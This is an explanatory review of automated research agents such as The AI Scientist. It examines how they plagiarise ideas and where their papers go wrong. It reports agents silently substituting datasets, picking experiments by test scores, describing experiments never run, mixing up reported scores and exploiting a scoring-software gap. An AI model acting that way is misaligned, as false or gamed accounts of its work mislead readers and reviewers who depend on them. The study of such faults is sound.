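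The template-free version searches the literature while it forms ideas, so it has more chances to find earlier work. But Yamada and colleagues concede that it can still write a paper on an idea others have explored without detecting the earlier work. Miyai and colleagues, whose system also relies on Semantic Scholar, call their own check for earlier work fragile and incomplete.

### A search for copied ideas

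In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tried to measure how often AI-generated research reuses other people's methods without credit. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents. Ten were papers that The AI Scientist's developers had showcased in 2024. The other 40 were research proposals from a separate system by Chenglei Si and colleagues, of which 36 were newly generated and four had already been published as examples.

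The experts had to assume plagiarism and look for the source, whereas reviewers in most studies of AI-generated ideas rate how novel an idea seems. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to one in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that the method borrowed a significant portion from two or three papers without credit. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

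They counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) met this standard with the source authors' confirmation, seven with a 5 and five with a 4. Including the experts' unconfirmed claims, the total was 18 (36%), but some of those scores might have fallen if the source authors had checked them. Of the ten papers by The AI Scientist, two received a 5 and one a 4, all confirmed. Ten papers give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. But the developers had picked these papers to show what the system could do, so three in ten is a poor result.

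One proposal from Si's system shows how a copied method can look new. Its way of estimating how confident a language model is in its answers matched a 2023 paper step by step. The proposal used a "resonance graph" where the paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard table of how strongly items are connected. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the methods were the same. Experts in an earlier study, who were not looking for sources, had missed the match. That study found that people rated the AI's proposals as more novel than human ones.

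Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could detect copied ideas. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. A language model given both the proposal and the original detected the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, as The AI Scientist does, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. If the models were equally good at comparing papers in both tests, the search found the right paper only about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Finding the source is therefore the main obstacle. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar detected none of the 36 copies tried on them.

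The test allowed five rounds of searching, while The AI Scientist can use up to ten, so its own check might do somewhat better. But each of these copies came from a single paper, which should make the source easier to find than if the method had combined several papers.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human-written documents for comparison. Experts who expect plagiarism and are told to find it would probably find some overlap in human proposals too, but nobody knows how much. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier work lowered the expert's score by two points or more, which suggests that some experts were too quick to find plagiarism. The study may also have missed cases, because its experts had limited time and could not know every paper in their field.

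### Whether the overlap is plagiarism

The AI Scientist's developers disputed the charge in a *Nature* feature about AI and plagiarism, arguing that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors. Byeongjun Park, a researcher whose methods closely resembled those in an AI-generated manuscript, did not think the similarity amounted to plagiarism. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, said that copied text is often detectable but that idea theft is almost impossible to prove.

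The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to call them plagiarism. For the documents that scored 5, the evidence that the methods match is good, although the people who confirmed it stood to gain credit. A missing citation matters less when the borrowed part is small. Missing citations may well be common in human papers, but that is a weak defence of a paper whose whole method already exists.

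Plagiarism also usually implies that someone knew where the idea came from. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work through careful rewording, but their study does not test this. A language model that combines familiar methods and gives them new names would produce the same result without any attempt to hide the source, and the original researcher would lose credit either way.

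Yamada and colleagues point out that people also reinvent ideas without knowing it. They add that when human researchers present their work, colleagues may tell them it has been done before, and that an AI system has fewer such opportunities. They suggest more literature checks and possibly human feedback. Asking the model for references may not help much, since models typically cited a few well-known papers when Gupta and Pruthi tried this in preliminary experiments.

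The AI Scientist also proposed an idea before a human team independently pursued it and published it in the journal *Physica D*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the idea as one of the system's more creative proposals, and Yamada and colleagues say that the human team carried it out better. The episode is only slight evidence of originality, because the system wrote hundreds of papers and a few were likely to anticipate later work by chance. But it shows that two papers can share an idea without one copying the other.

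The *Nature* editorial of March 2026 pointed out that a model's sources of inspiration are hard to trace. The AI Scientist can record the papers it finds on Semantic Scholar, but the underlying model may also have learned a method from a paper in its training data, and the system has no record of that. Even a developer who wanted to credit every source would often be unable to identify them, whereas people can at least be asked what they had read.

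## Research faults that the finished paper does not show

The accepted paper's test set was full of training examples, but the paper stated the opposite. Only the code showed the overlap, so the workshop reviewers could not have learned of it from the paper.

Whether a person or an AI system wrote it, a paper gives the final design, the datasets and the scores but usually leaves out the discarded runs and the order in which the author made decisions. Suppose one team tests a single method once and gets 83% accuracy, while another tries 50 versions and reports only the best, which also got 83%. The two papers could be identical, yet the second result is weaker evidence because the best of 50 scores is probably partly due to luck. Reviewers mostly trust authors to disclose this. Each extra version takes human authors time, whereas an automated system can try dozens in a few hours.

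Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University, looked for hidden faults of this kind in the template-free version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a person's research idea through a literature review, planning, experiments and a written report. They released their study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, in September 2025 and revised it that December. They used each system's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote The AI Scientist's code because Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

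### Four faults and an invented task

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end, to measure how well the final version does on new data.

Luo and colleagues studied four departures from good practice:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection** is choosing datasets on which a method will score well and ignoring harder or more representative ones. (A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods.)
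- **Data leakage** is letting information from the test set influence the model.
- **Metric misuse** is reporting the measure of success that makes a result look best instead of the one that suits the question.
- **Post-hoc selection bias** is testing many versions and reporting only the one that did best on the test set. It is closely related to p-hacking.

A language model may have seen any well-known dataset during training, so a good result could come from memory. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule combines conditions such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". The system has to develop a program that learns to classify the strings, then write a paper about it.

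### Choosing the datasets

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, ranging from easy to very hard. They gave each a random five-letter name, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. They did not tell the system how difficult each dataset was, but they gave it an invented figure for the best earlier accuracy on each, which was higher for easier datasets.

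Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. A system choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. This suggests that a dataset's suitability for the question had little effect on the choice. The list was in random order, so the pattern did not favour easy datasets.

The AI Scientist tended to choose easy datasets. Of the 1,000 ideas it generated, 350 named datasets, and easy datasets made up 47% of the choices and hard ones 9%. An even spread would have been 20% each. When Luo and colleagues removed the earlier accuracy figures and had it generate another 1,000 ideas, the share of easy datasets fell to 18%.

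The reason for this clear bias is uncertain. The system was told to justify its choice of datasets partly by how they fitted its "algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable selection. But it was also told to show improvements over the earlier results, which is harder when the earlier score is high. It may simply have taken a high score as the sign of a good dataset.

Both systems made these choices before running any experiments, so they could not have picked datasets to suit their results. *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of Kasirzadeh, describes the systems as choosing favourable benchmarks after they had results. The study did not find this, which would be a more serious fault.

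### Test data and substituted data

To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues gave the wrong label to 20% or 30% of the test strings. Even a program that had learned the hidden rule would have its answers for those strings marked wrong, so it could not score much above 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The researchers ran each system 20 times.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist scored between 97% and 100% in four runs and slightly exceeded the limit in a fifth run.

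The researchers read the code and found that both systems had changed the data in some runs, either by using only part of the dataset or by generating a new one. Neither system had accessed the test data during training. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist did so in the five runs with high scores, and its papers did not always mention it.

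The new data probably had few or no wrong labels, since a perfect score would otherwise be almost impossible. A score of 100% on a benchmark where the previous best was 70% would look like a major advance to someone reading only the paper.

In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk given in December 2025, Kasirzadeh said that such systems peek at test data during training. The paper concludes that they do not. Kasirzadeh may have been loosely summarizing the substituted datasets, or the way test scores affect which result a system keeps.

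### Choosing the measure of success

The metric test needed two measures that were equally reasonable but could disagree. Luo and colleagues invented shape-weighted accuracy, in which a string counts more if it contains more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = (total number of kinds of shape in the correctly classified strings) ÷ (total number of kinds of shape in all strings)

Shape-weighted accuracy weights each string by how many kinds of shape it has, so a string with four counts four times as much as a string with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the test strings that had all four shapes, or 30% of those that had all four colours. The first change lowers shape-weighted accuracy more, and the second lowers colour-weighted accuracy more. A system that chose its measure to make its results look good would report whichever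 one fell less.

Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the more favourable of the two. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the more favourable one, but three runs are too few to suggest a habit, given how much the order of the list affected the results it reported.

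The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs. In two runs it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, which was the less favourable measure both times. In the remaining 16 runs (40%), it went against its instructions and replaced both required measures with something else, such as the training error or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but their test did not show whether the replacements made the results look better.

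### Keeping the best result

The test for post-hoc selection produced the clearest evidence of a fault. In both systems, a language model compares experiments and decides which to build on or report. Luo and colleagues found that this model could see the test scores.

They collected 20 research projects and took five experiments from each, ranked so that the one with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. Everything else stayed the same. Each system chose from each version of each set ten times, which gave 200 choices per version.

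| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

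The test scores influenced which experiment The AI Scientist chose. When the scores were reversed, it went from never choosing the fifth experiment to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory changed less and still chose the first experiment most often.

The reversed sets were artificial. An experiment that does badly in training and very well on the test set is suspicious, and a careful researcher would look for a mistake before reporting it. The AI Scientist often picked such an experiment as the best. However, the study measured only the choice among five edited records, not how much this choice inflates the scores in the system's actual papers.

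Both The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory engaged in post-hoc selection and made undisclosed changes to the data. Only The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets, although Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets was no better reasoned. Neither system trained on the test data or consistently chose the more favourable measure.

### How a search can produce a false finding

A statistical test at the 5% level wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If a researcher runs such a test on each of 20 ideas that have no effect, the chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. A paper about only the idea with that result could describe a real experiment and a correct calculation, and still be misleading because it left out the other 19.

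Picking the highest of many scores can make a chance difference look like an improvement, as can comparing scores without a significance test, which machine-learning papers often do. The template-free version's settings allow up to 57 variants across the four stages of its search. If all 57 had a true accuracy of 80% and the system tested each on 1,000 examples, chance would typically shift each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 57 would score about 83% on average, even though all the variants were equally good. The real effect would be smaller, because some variants crash and those tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes.

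This can happen whenever the system keeps its best branch, because the language model that chooses the branch relies partly on performance figures. Yamada and colleagues instruct the system to save training and validation results, but if its code also calculates a test score, the model choosing the branch may see that too.

The system repeats its runs with different random starting values, which helps to expose results that depended on a lucky start. If the repeats use the same test examples, they do not show whether a variant just happens to suit those examples.

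A properly held-out test set would solve this problem. The system could try any number of variants and choose one by its validation score, and a separate program would then test that variant once. In the example with 20 useless ideas, the lucky one would have only a 5% chance of succeeding again on fresh data, so the chance of a false finding would fall from 64% to about 3%.

A held-out test would not prevent selection outside the system, because someone could still run the whole process 20 times and submit the paper with the best result.

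The *Nature* editorial of March 2026, which the Gambian newspaper The Point reprinted as *AI scientists are changing research- institutions!* (2026), warned about models that repeat an analysis until they find something significant, and cited a description of this as "automated, large-scale P hacking". Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist does favour good test scores when it can see them, which supports the description of the mechanism. Their results are little evidence of its scale, because nobody has counted how many of the system's papers report a result that was only luck. The accepted workshop paper is not an example, since it reported no improvement.

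### The charge of fabrication

Shah presented the study at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver on 6 May 2026, and the journal *Science* covered the talk. The opening of its report, which Library Learning Space (2026) reproduced, lists "making up data" and p-hacking among the systems' faults. Finding these faults took a lot of detective work, so researchers who use such systems might publish the same faults without knowing.

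A Chinese translation of the report in the journal 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*) gives more of Shah's explanation. The systems consist of several modules that pass data to one another. When data went missing between modules, a system sometimes generated a replacement, which Shah called completely unexpected. The team had been checking whether unusually high scores came from peeking at the test data, and found the invented datasets in the logs instead. The logs also included a reason for generating the new data, which was to speed up training.

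Samuel Schmidgall, a computer scientist who helped develop Agent Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that the "core findings are worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. He added that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Clune likewise said the team does not advise people to publish the system's output as it stands.

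Both replies are reasonable warnings to users, but they leave most of the problem unsolved. To detect a substituted dataset, a supervisor would have to check which file the code loaded, because even a careful reading of the paper would not reveal the substitution. That check would use up much of the time the system was meant to save.

In the runs that Luo and colleagues describe, the systems ran real experiments on data they had generated or cut down, then sometimes reported that they had used the original benchmark. They did not make up the accuracy figures. The NDTV article reported that the systems fabricated results when experiments went badly, but the paper does not describe this. Still, a score on one dataset presented as a score on another is a false result, and a journal would have good reason to retract a paper that contained it.

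### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

A person who secretly replaced a dataset would be dishonest, because they would know the truth and want readers to believe something false. Kasirzadeh attributed a similar motive to the systems, saying in the Schmidt Sciences profile that they made up data "simply to make performance look stronger than it was".

There is only weak evidence that the systems were trying to make their results look good. The reason recorded in the logs was speed, and Agent Laboratory's invented dataset produced a score of 66%, below the limit of 70%. A system trying to make its results look good would probably also have chosen the more favourable measure, but neither system did so consistently.

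A simpler explanation is the design of The AI Scientist. Its search marks programs that crash as buggy and stops experiments after an hour. A program that generates its own data will not crash over a missing dataset, and a small dataset makes it easier to finish in time. Luo and colleagues likewise suggest that the system's internal feedback favours quick solutions that score well. The substitution may take up only a few lines of a long program, so the model that writes the paper may miss it or treat it as a detail.

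The design leads even more directly to post-hoc selection, because the developers asked a language model to pick the most promising experiment and let it see the test scores.

But better design may not be enough. *Jr. AI Scientist*'s writing agent made up experiments after its developers had told it not to, which is harder to blame on a missing file. *AI scientists produce results* (April 2026) concludes that changing the software around a language model cannot by itself repair faulty scientific reasoning, and that developers would have to train the models to reason well.

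Some of the papers can therefore fairly be called dishonest, in the sense that they would mislead a reader. But the study does not show that either system intended to deceive, so "unreliable" fits the evidence better. Intent matters for the remedy because hiding the test set would stop the selection bias whatever the model's motives were, but a model that knowingly gave false accounts of its work might also falsify the logs that reviewers would use to check it.

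### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an outsider could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, first with only the task description and the paper, and then also with the code and the execution logs, which record each step, run and intermediate result.

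| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects detected with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

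The model did no better than guessing when it looked for faults using the paper alone, but it was right about three times in four with the logs and code. The detection rate of about 80% in the translated *Science* report is for data leakage, not the average.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they altered the code and the logs. If they left the text of the paper unchanged, a judge who saw only the paper was bound to miss the leakage. However, the gap was also large for the other two faults. The second weakness is that a language model did the judging. A human expert might notice more in a paper, such as a suspiciously high score.

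The checks are wrong too often to justify rejecting papers automatically. If the four checks make mistakes independently, a paper with none of the faults would have about a 77% chance of failing at least one. A journal could use the checks to decide where to look, but someone would have to confirm each problem in the code.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper by such a system, and audit them. The logs would reveal post-hoc selection only if they covered abandoned branches as well as the reported experiment, and showed which scores the system had when it chose between them. They would also have to record which files each program loaded to reveal substituted data. Few reviewers could read all this, so a language model would probably have to go through it first.

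Schmidgall agreed that reviewing the text alone is no longer enough for AI-generated research. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told *Science* that most publishers already require authors to disclose their use of AI, but that this may not be enough. She said so many things can go wrong that it is hard to predict which safeguards journals will need.

Luo and colleagues caution that their method may miss deliberate concealment or faults that never appear in the logs. An author could delete failed runs before submitting, or run the system 20 times and submit the results and log of only one.

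### Checks on newer systems

Newer research agents have the same problem, although their developers and testers now check the records more often. In *Into the Unknown*, the assessment behind EconoTimes' figure of 84%, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 scientific papers with code and data, and a new research direction for each, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories. Each agent had to submit a follow-up paper, its code and its logs.

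*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in such papers, describes the integrity check. A language model graded every submission four times, checking, among other things, whether the reported values matched the recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Only three agents had any papers pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

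One failed item was enough to fail the whole check, so the result does not mean that most of the claims in these papers were false. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have been lenient with its own papers. The agents had received the rules in advance, including the requirement that every number match an entry in the logs, so these failures are harder to blame on missing instructions.

The successor to The AI Scientist also has more built-in checks. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system whose agents verify their own work and must meet a list of criteria at every stage. This may catch missing data and unsupported claims, but Lee and colleagues identify lenient self-checking as one of the recurring weaknesses behind the failures they found. Self-checking also does not reduce selection bias unless the system hides test scores from the agent that chooses between experiments.

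A project that Schmidgall co-led had more encouraging results. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the resulting research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance. Such a ledger lets a reviewer trace a number to its source in moments, but it does not show whether the agent chose that number from many others. A reviewer would still need the records of the runs that the paper left out.

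## Whether automated scoring and better models answer the quality criticism

The team's main reply to the quality criticism is that the papers get better as language models do. Yamada and colleagues ran the system with about a dozen models released between 2023 and 2025, and the Automated Reviewer scored the papers out of 10. Papers from newer models tended to score higher, and the trend line explains about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). If release date made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 times (P < 0.00001).

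Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments, but the gain was modest. The team compared four sizes of tree search, with 30 papers at each size, and the average scores were all between about 3.2 and 4.0. Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

Sakana AI called the first result "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be much more capable. The Vector Institute, in its summary of the work by Lu and colleagues, describes the current system as "a floor, not a ceiling".

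In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data or computing power. A line through scores plotted against release dates shows a much looser relationship. Each point averages only three or six papers. The graph also combines papers from both versions of the system, and most models appear only once, so the change of version may account for part of the rise. Even with the newest models tested, the team describes the average paper as coming close to borderline for a workshop.

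These objections are minor, since better models probably do write better papers. A more serious objection is that the Automated Reviewer produced every score in both results, so the reply is only as reliable as its scores.

### How the Automated Reviewer compares with people

The current Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GPT-4o. To test it, the team compared its decisions with the conference's on ICLR submissions whose outcomes were already public. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training along with the decisions. The other set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones, so memorization explains little of the result.

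The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. They measure how well one committee's decisions matched the other's.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer (2025 papers) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
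| Random decisions (2025 papers) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Rejecting everything (2025 papers) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The false negative rate is the share of acceptable papers that a reviewer rejects. "Acceptable" means only that the conference or the other committee accepted the paper.

The Automated Reviewer and the human committee had the same balanced accuracy but made opposite mistakes. The committee rejected about half of the acceptable papers and accepted 17% of the others. The Automated Reviewer rejected only 17% of the acceptable papers but accepted 52% of the others. A coin toss would accept about 50%, so it was no better than chance at rejecting weak papers, although it was much better than chance at recognising good ones.

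The last row of the table shows why plain accuracy can mislead. The conference rejected 56% of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a program that rejected every paper would be right 56% of the time. The Automated Reviewer was right 63% of the time. On the older papers, both were right 65% of the time.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 249 of the 300 good papers and 364 of the other 700, so 41% of the 613 accepted papers would deserve acceptance. Reviewers with the human error rates would accept 144 of the good papers and 119 of the others, so 55% of the 263 accepted papers would deserve acceptance. But they would reject 156 good papers, while the Automated Reviewer would reject 51. A lenient reviewer may be useful for a first screening if an editor wants to miss no good papers, but its approval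 is poor evidence that a machine-written paper is good.

Sakana AI also points out that the Automated Reviewer beats the human committee on the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the committee scored 0.49 on the NeurIPS papers. But at the same error rates, F1 is higher when more of the papers are good. In the 2025 sample 44% were acceptable, while the human figures imply about 29% for the NeurIPS papers. Most of the advantage disappears in a pool with 29% acceptable papers, where the same error rates give the Automated Reviewer an F1 of about 0.53 and the committee about 0.50.

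Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. They explain that ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and that the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not support Sakana AI's unqualified statement that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance".

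The leniency weakens the scaling claim less than it weakens any claim about a single paper. To detect a trend, a reviewer only has to rank papers roughly correctly, because averaging many scores cancels out random mistakes. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, the Automated Reviewer ranks the accepted one higher about 65% of the time. That is enough to detect a large improvement, provided the reviewer's mistakes do not favour newer models.

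### Why agreement on human papers may not carry over

People wrote the papers in both ICLR sets, so the test did not include any papers written by AI. Sakana AI's announcement is easy to misread on this point because it describes the Automated Reviewer as reliable for "newly written AI papers", meaning papers about AI.

People who write clear papers with full ablation studies have usually taken care over their experiments too, so a program can predict a conference's decisions fairly well from surface features of the text. Language models weaken the link between clear writing and careful experiments, because they can write a clear, orderly account of an experiment that went wrong.

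Experts have seen the same pattern in research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote proposals from the literature available in 2025. Experts compared some of them with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

AI-written papers also have faults that are probably rare in the papers used to test the Automated Reviewer. Few human authors describe experiments they never ran, as the writing agent of *Jr. AI Scientist* did to satisfy an AI reviewer. A program that reads only the manuscript cannot detect this.

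Newer models write better, so an automated reviewer that responds to good writing would give their papers higher scores even if the experiments were no sounder. This could explain part of the upward trend. The experiments have probably improved too, since newer models are also much better at programming, but the team's graph doesn't show how much of the trend comes from each. Human experts could find out by scoring a sample of papers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and by reading the code.

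### Other tests of AI judges

Sakana AI's own later work gives the Automated Reviewer some support. Ha and four co-authors had the Agentic Scientist, the successor to The AI Scientist, carry out 70 research projects on five tasks. Each task had a numerical measure of success, so they could compare the Automated Reviewer's score for each paper with how well the paper's method worked. After ranking the results within each task, they found a correlation of 0.44 between the two. Better methods tended to get better reviews, but differences in performance account for only about a fifth of the variation in review scores. For one task, designing a learned optimizer, there was little association.

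That is better evidence than agreement on human papers, because AI wrote all 70 papers. But the Automated Reviewer may have been responding to the figures printed in each paper, and it would respond the same way if those figures were wrong.

In a benchmark from the summer of 2026, *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal used three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to score 75 AI-written papers from 1 to 5. They gave 15 research proposals to both versions of The AI Scientist and to two other systems, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. They added the papers that FARS, a commercial system, had already written on the same proposals.

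Both versions of The AI Scientist scored at or near the bottom of the scale. Claude gave a 1 to all 60 papers by the four systems, and Gemini gave a 1 to all but one. GPT-5.4's scores were slightly higher, averaging 1.87 for the template-based version and 1.67 for the template-free one. FARS averaged between 2.1 and 2.5, depending on the judge. In comments on one proposal, the judges wrote that both versions had never turned the core method into something a person could carry out.

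The benchmark's set-up put The AI Scientist at a disadvantage. All four systems ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. FARS had written the proposals itself and used 160 processors for its experiments. The AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, and a language model then merged them into one, which could easily have made a coherent paper worse. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what The AI Scientist can do with a current model.

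Ravideshik and Kejriwal also argue that their results validate automated reviewing, because Gemini's and Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.907. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the gap between the FARS papers and the rest. Among the 15 FARS papers, the only group in which the scores vary much, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.17. Both models gave some papers very low scores, but their rankings of the better papers hardly matched. Across all 75 papers, none of which was scored by a person, GPT-5.4's correlation with each of the other two models was about 0.32.

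Even strong agreement between models would not prove that they were right. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked models to choose between possible next steps for 19 recent machine-learning papers. Several models differed from the papers' authors in some of the same ways. The authors may also be wrong about what to do next. But judges with a common bias will agree whether or not they are correct, so adding more of them does not remove the bias.

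In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. To get pairs of proposals with a fairly clear winner, they kept only the 92 where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

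The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the winner 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question, which would lower their accuracy most when both proposals answer the same question.

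The researchers themselves found the task hard. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was only 53%, and some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. TASTE also covers proposals in one field, not finished papers, which give a judge more information. Still, the models did poorly on the only one of these tests that compares AI judges' verdicts with careful human judgements of AI-written research.

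### What a newer model changed, and what it did not

The second part of the reply about better models is that newer systems will remove the faults critics found in 2024 and 2025. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful test of this in *ScientistOne*, because they ran the template-free version of The AI Scientist with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than those used for the workshop papers.

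Meng and colleagues at Google built ScientistOne, a system that links each claim in a paper to a source as it writes. They compared it with The AI Scientist and three other systems on five problems in computer engineering, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud data centres. Each system wrote three papers on each problem. ScholarPeer, Google's automated reviewer, accepted none of The AI Scientist's 15 papers and gave them an average score of 2.5 out of 10. It accepted six of ScientistOne's papers, which averaged 4.5 across all 15.

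The AI Scientist's programs were far better than its papers. Every problem came with software that scores solutions, so the group could rerun each program and compare it with the best human solution. The best of The AI Scientist's three attempts beat the human solution on four problems and came within 0.2% of it on the fifth. ScholarPeer rated its papers 3.1 out of 4 for clarity, slightly above ScientistOne's 3.0, but only 1.5 for soundness.

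An audit of the papers found that none of The AI Scientist's 159 references was invented, because the system took them from a literature database before writing. This is an improvement on the results of the earlier evaluations, but the audit checked only whether each cited work existed, not whether it supported the sentence citing it.

The reported results were much less reliable. The group could check the main score in 12 of the papers, and it matched a rerun of the submitted program in only five. In four of the other seven, the paper had taken its score from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation study, when the chosen program had scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. But one of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so part of the problem may be that the writing model received results from all four stages of the search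 and mixed them up.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The AI Scientist is built to train neural networks, and it did that instead of solving the problems until the group rewrote its instructions in 14 places. Its original developers might have adapted it better. Google made both the winning system and the reviewer, and no human expert reviewed the papers. However, all five systems used the same language model, so the gap between them must come from how developers built and adapted each one. A newer model alone was not enough for The AI Scientist to produce papers that this reviewer would accept.

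ScientistOne did much better in the audit. None of its 337 references were invented, and all 12 scores the group could check were correct. However, one paper described a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed set of routing rules that used no language model. Another solution raised its score by exploiting a gap in the scoring software. Only one of the five AI judges noticed, so the official count of rule violations is zero. Quality also varied widely, with three papers on the same problem scoring 1, 3 and 8.

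### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI released the Agentic Scientist in October 2026. One of its agents must first write a falsifiable hypothesis and a checklist for testing it. A second agent runs the experiment and must satisfy the checklist. Later agents run ablations and comparisons, and another checks the finished paper's claims against the recorded results.

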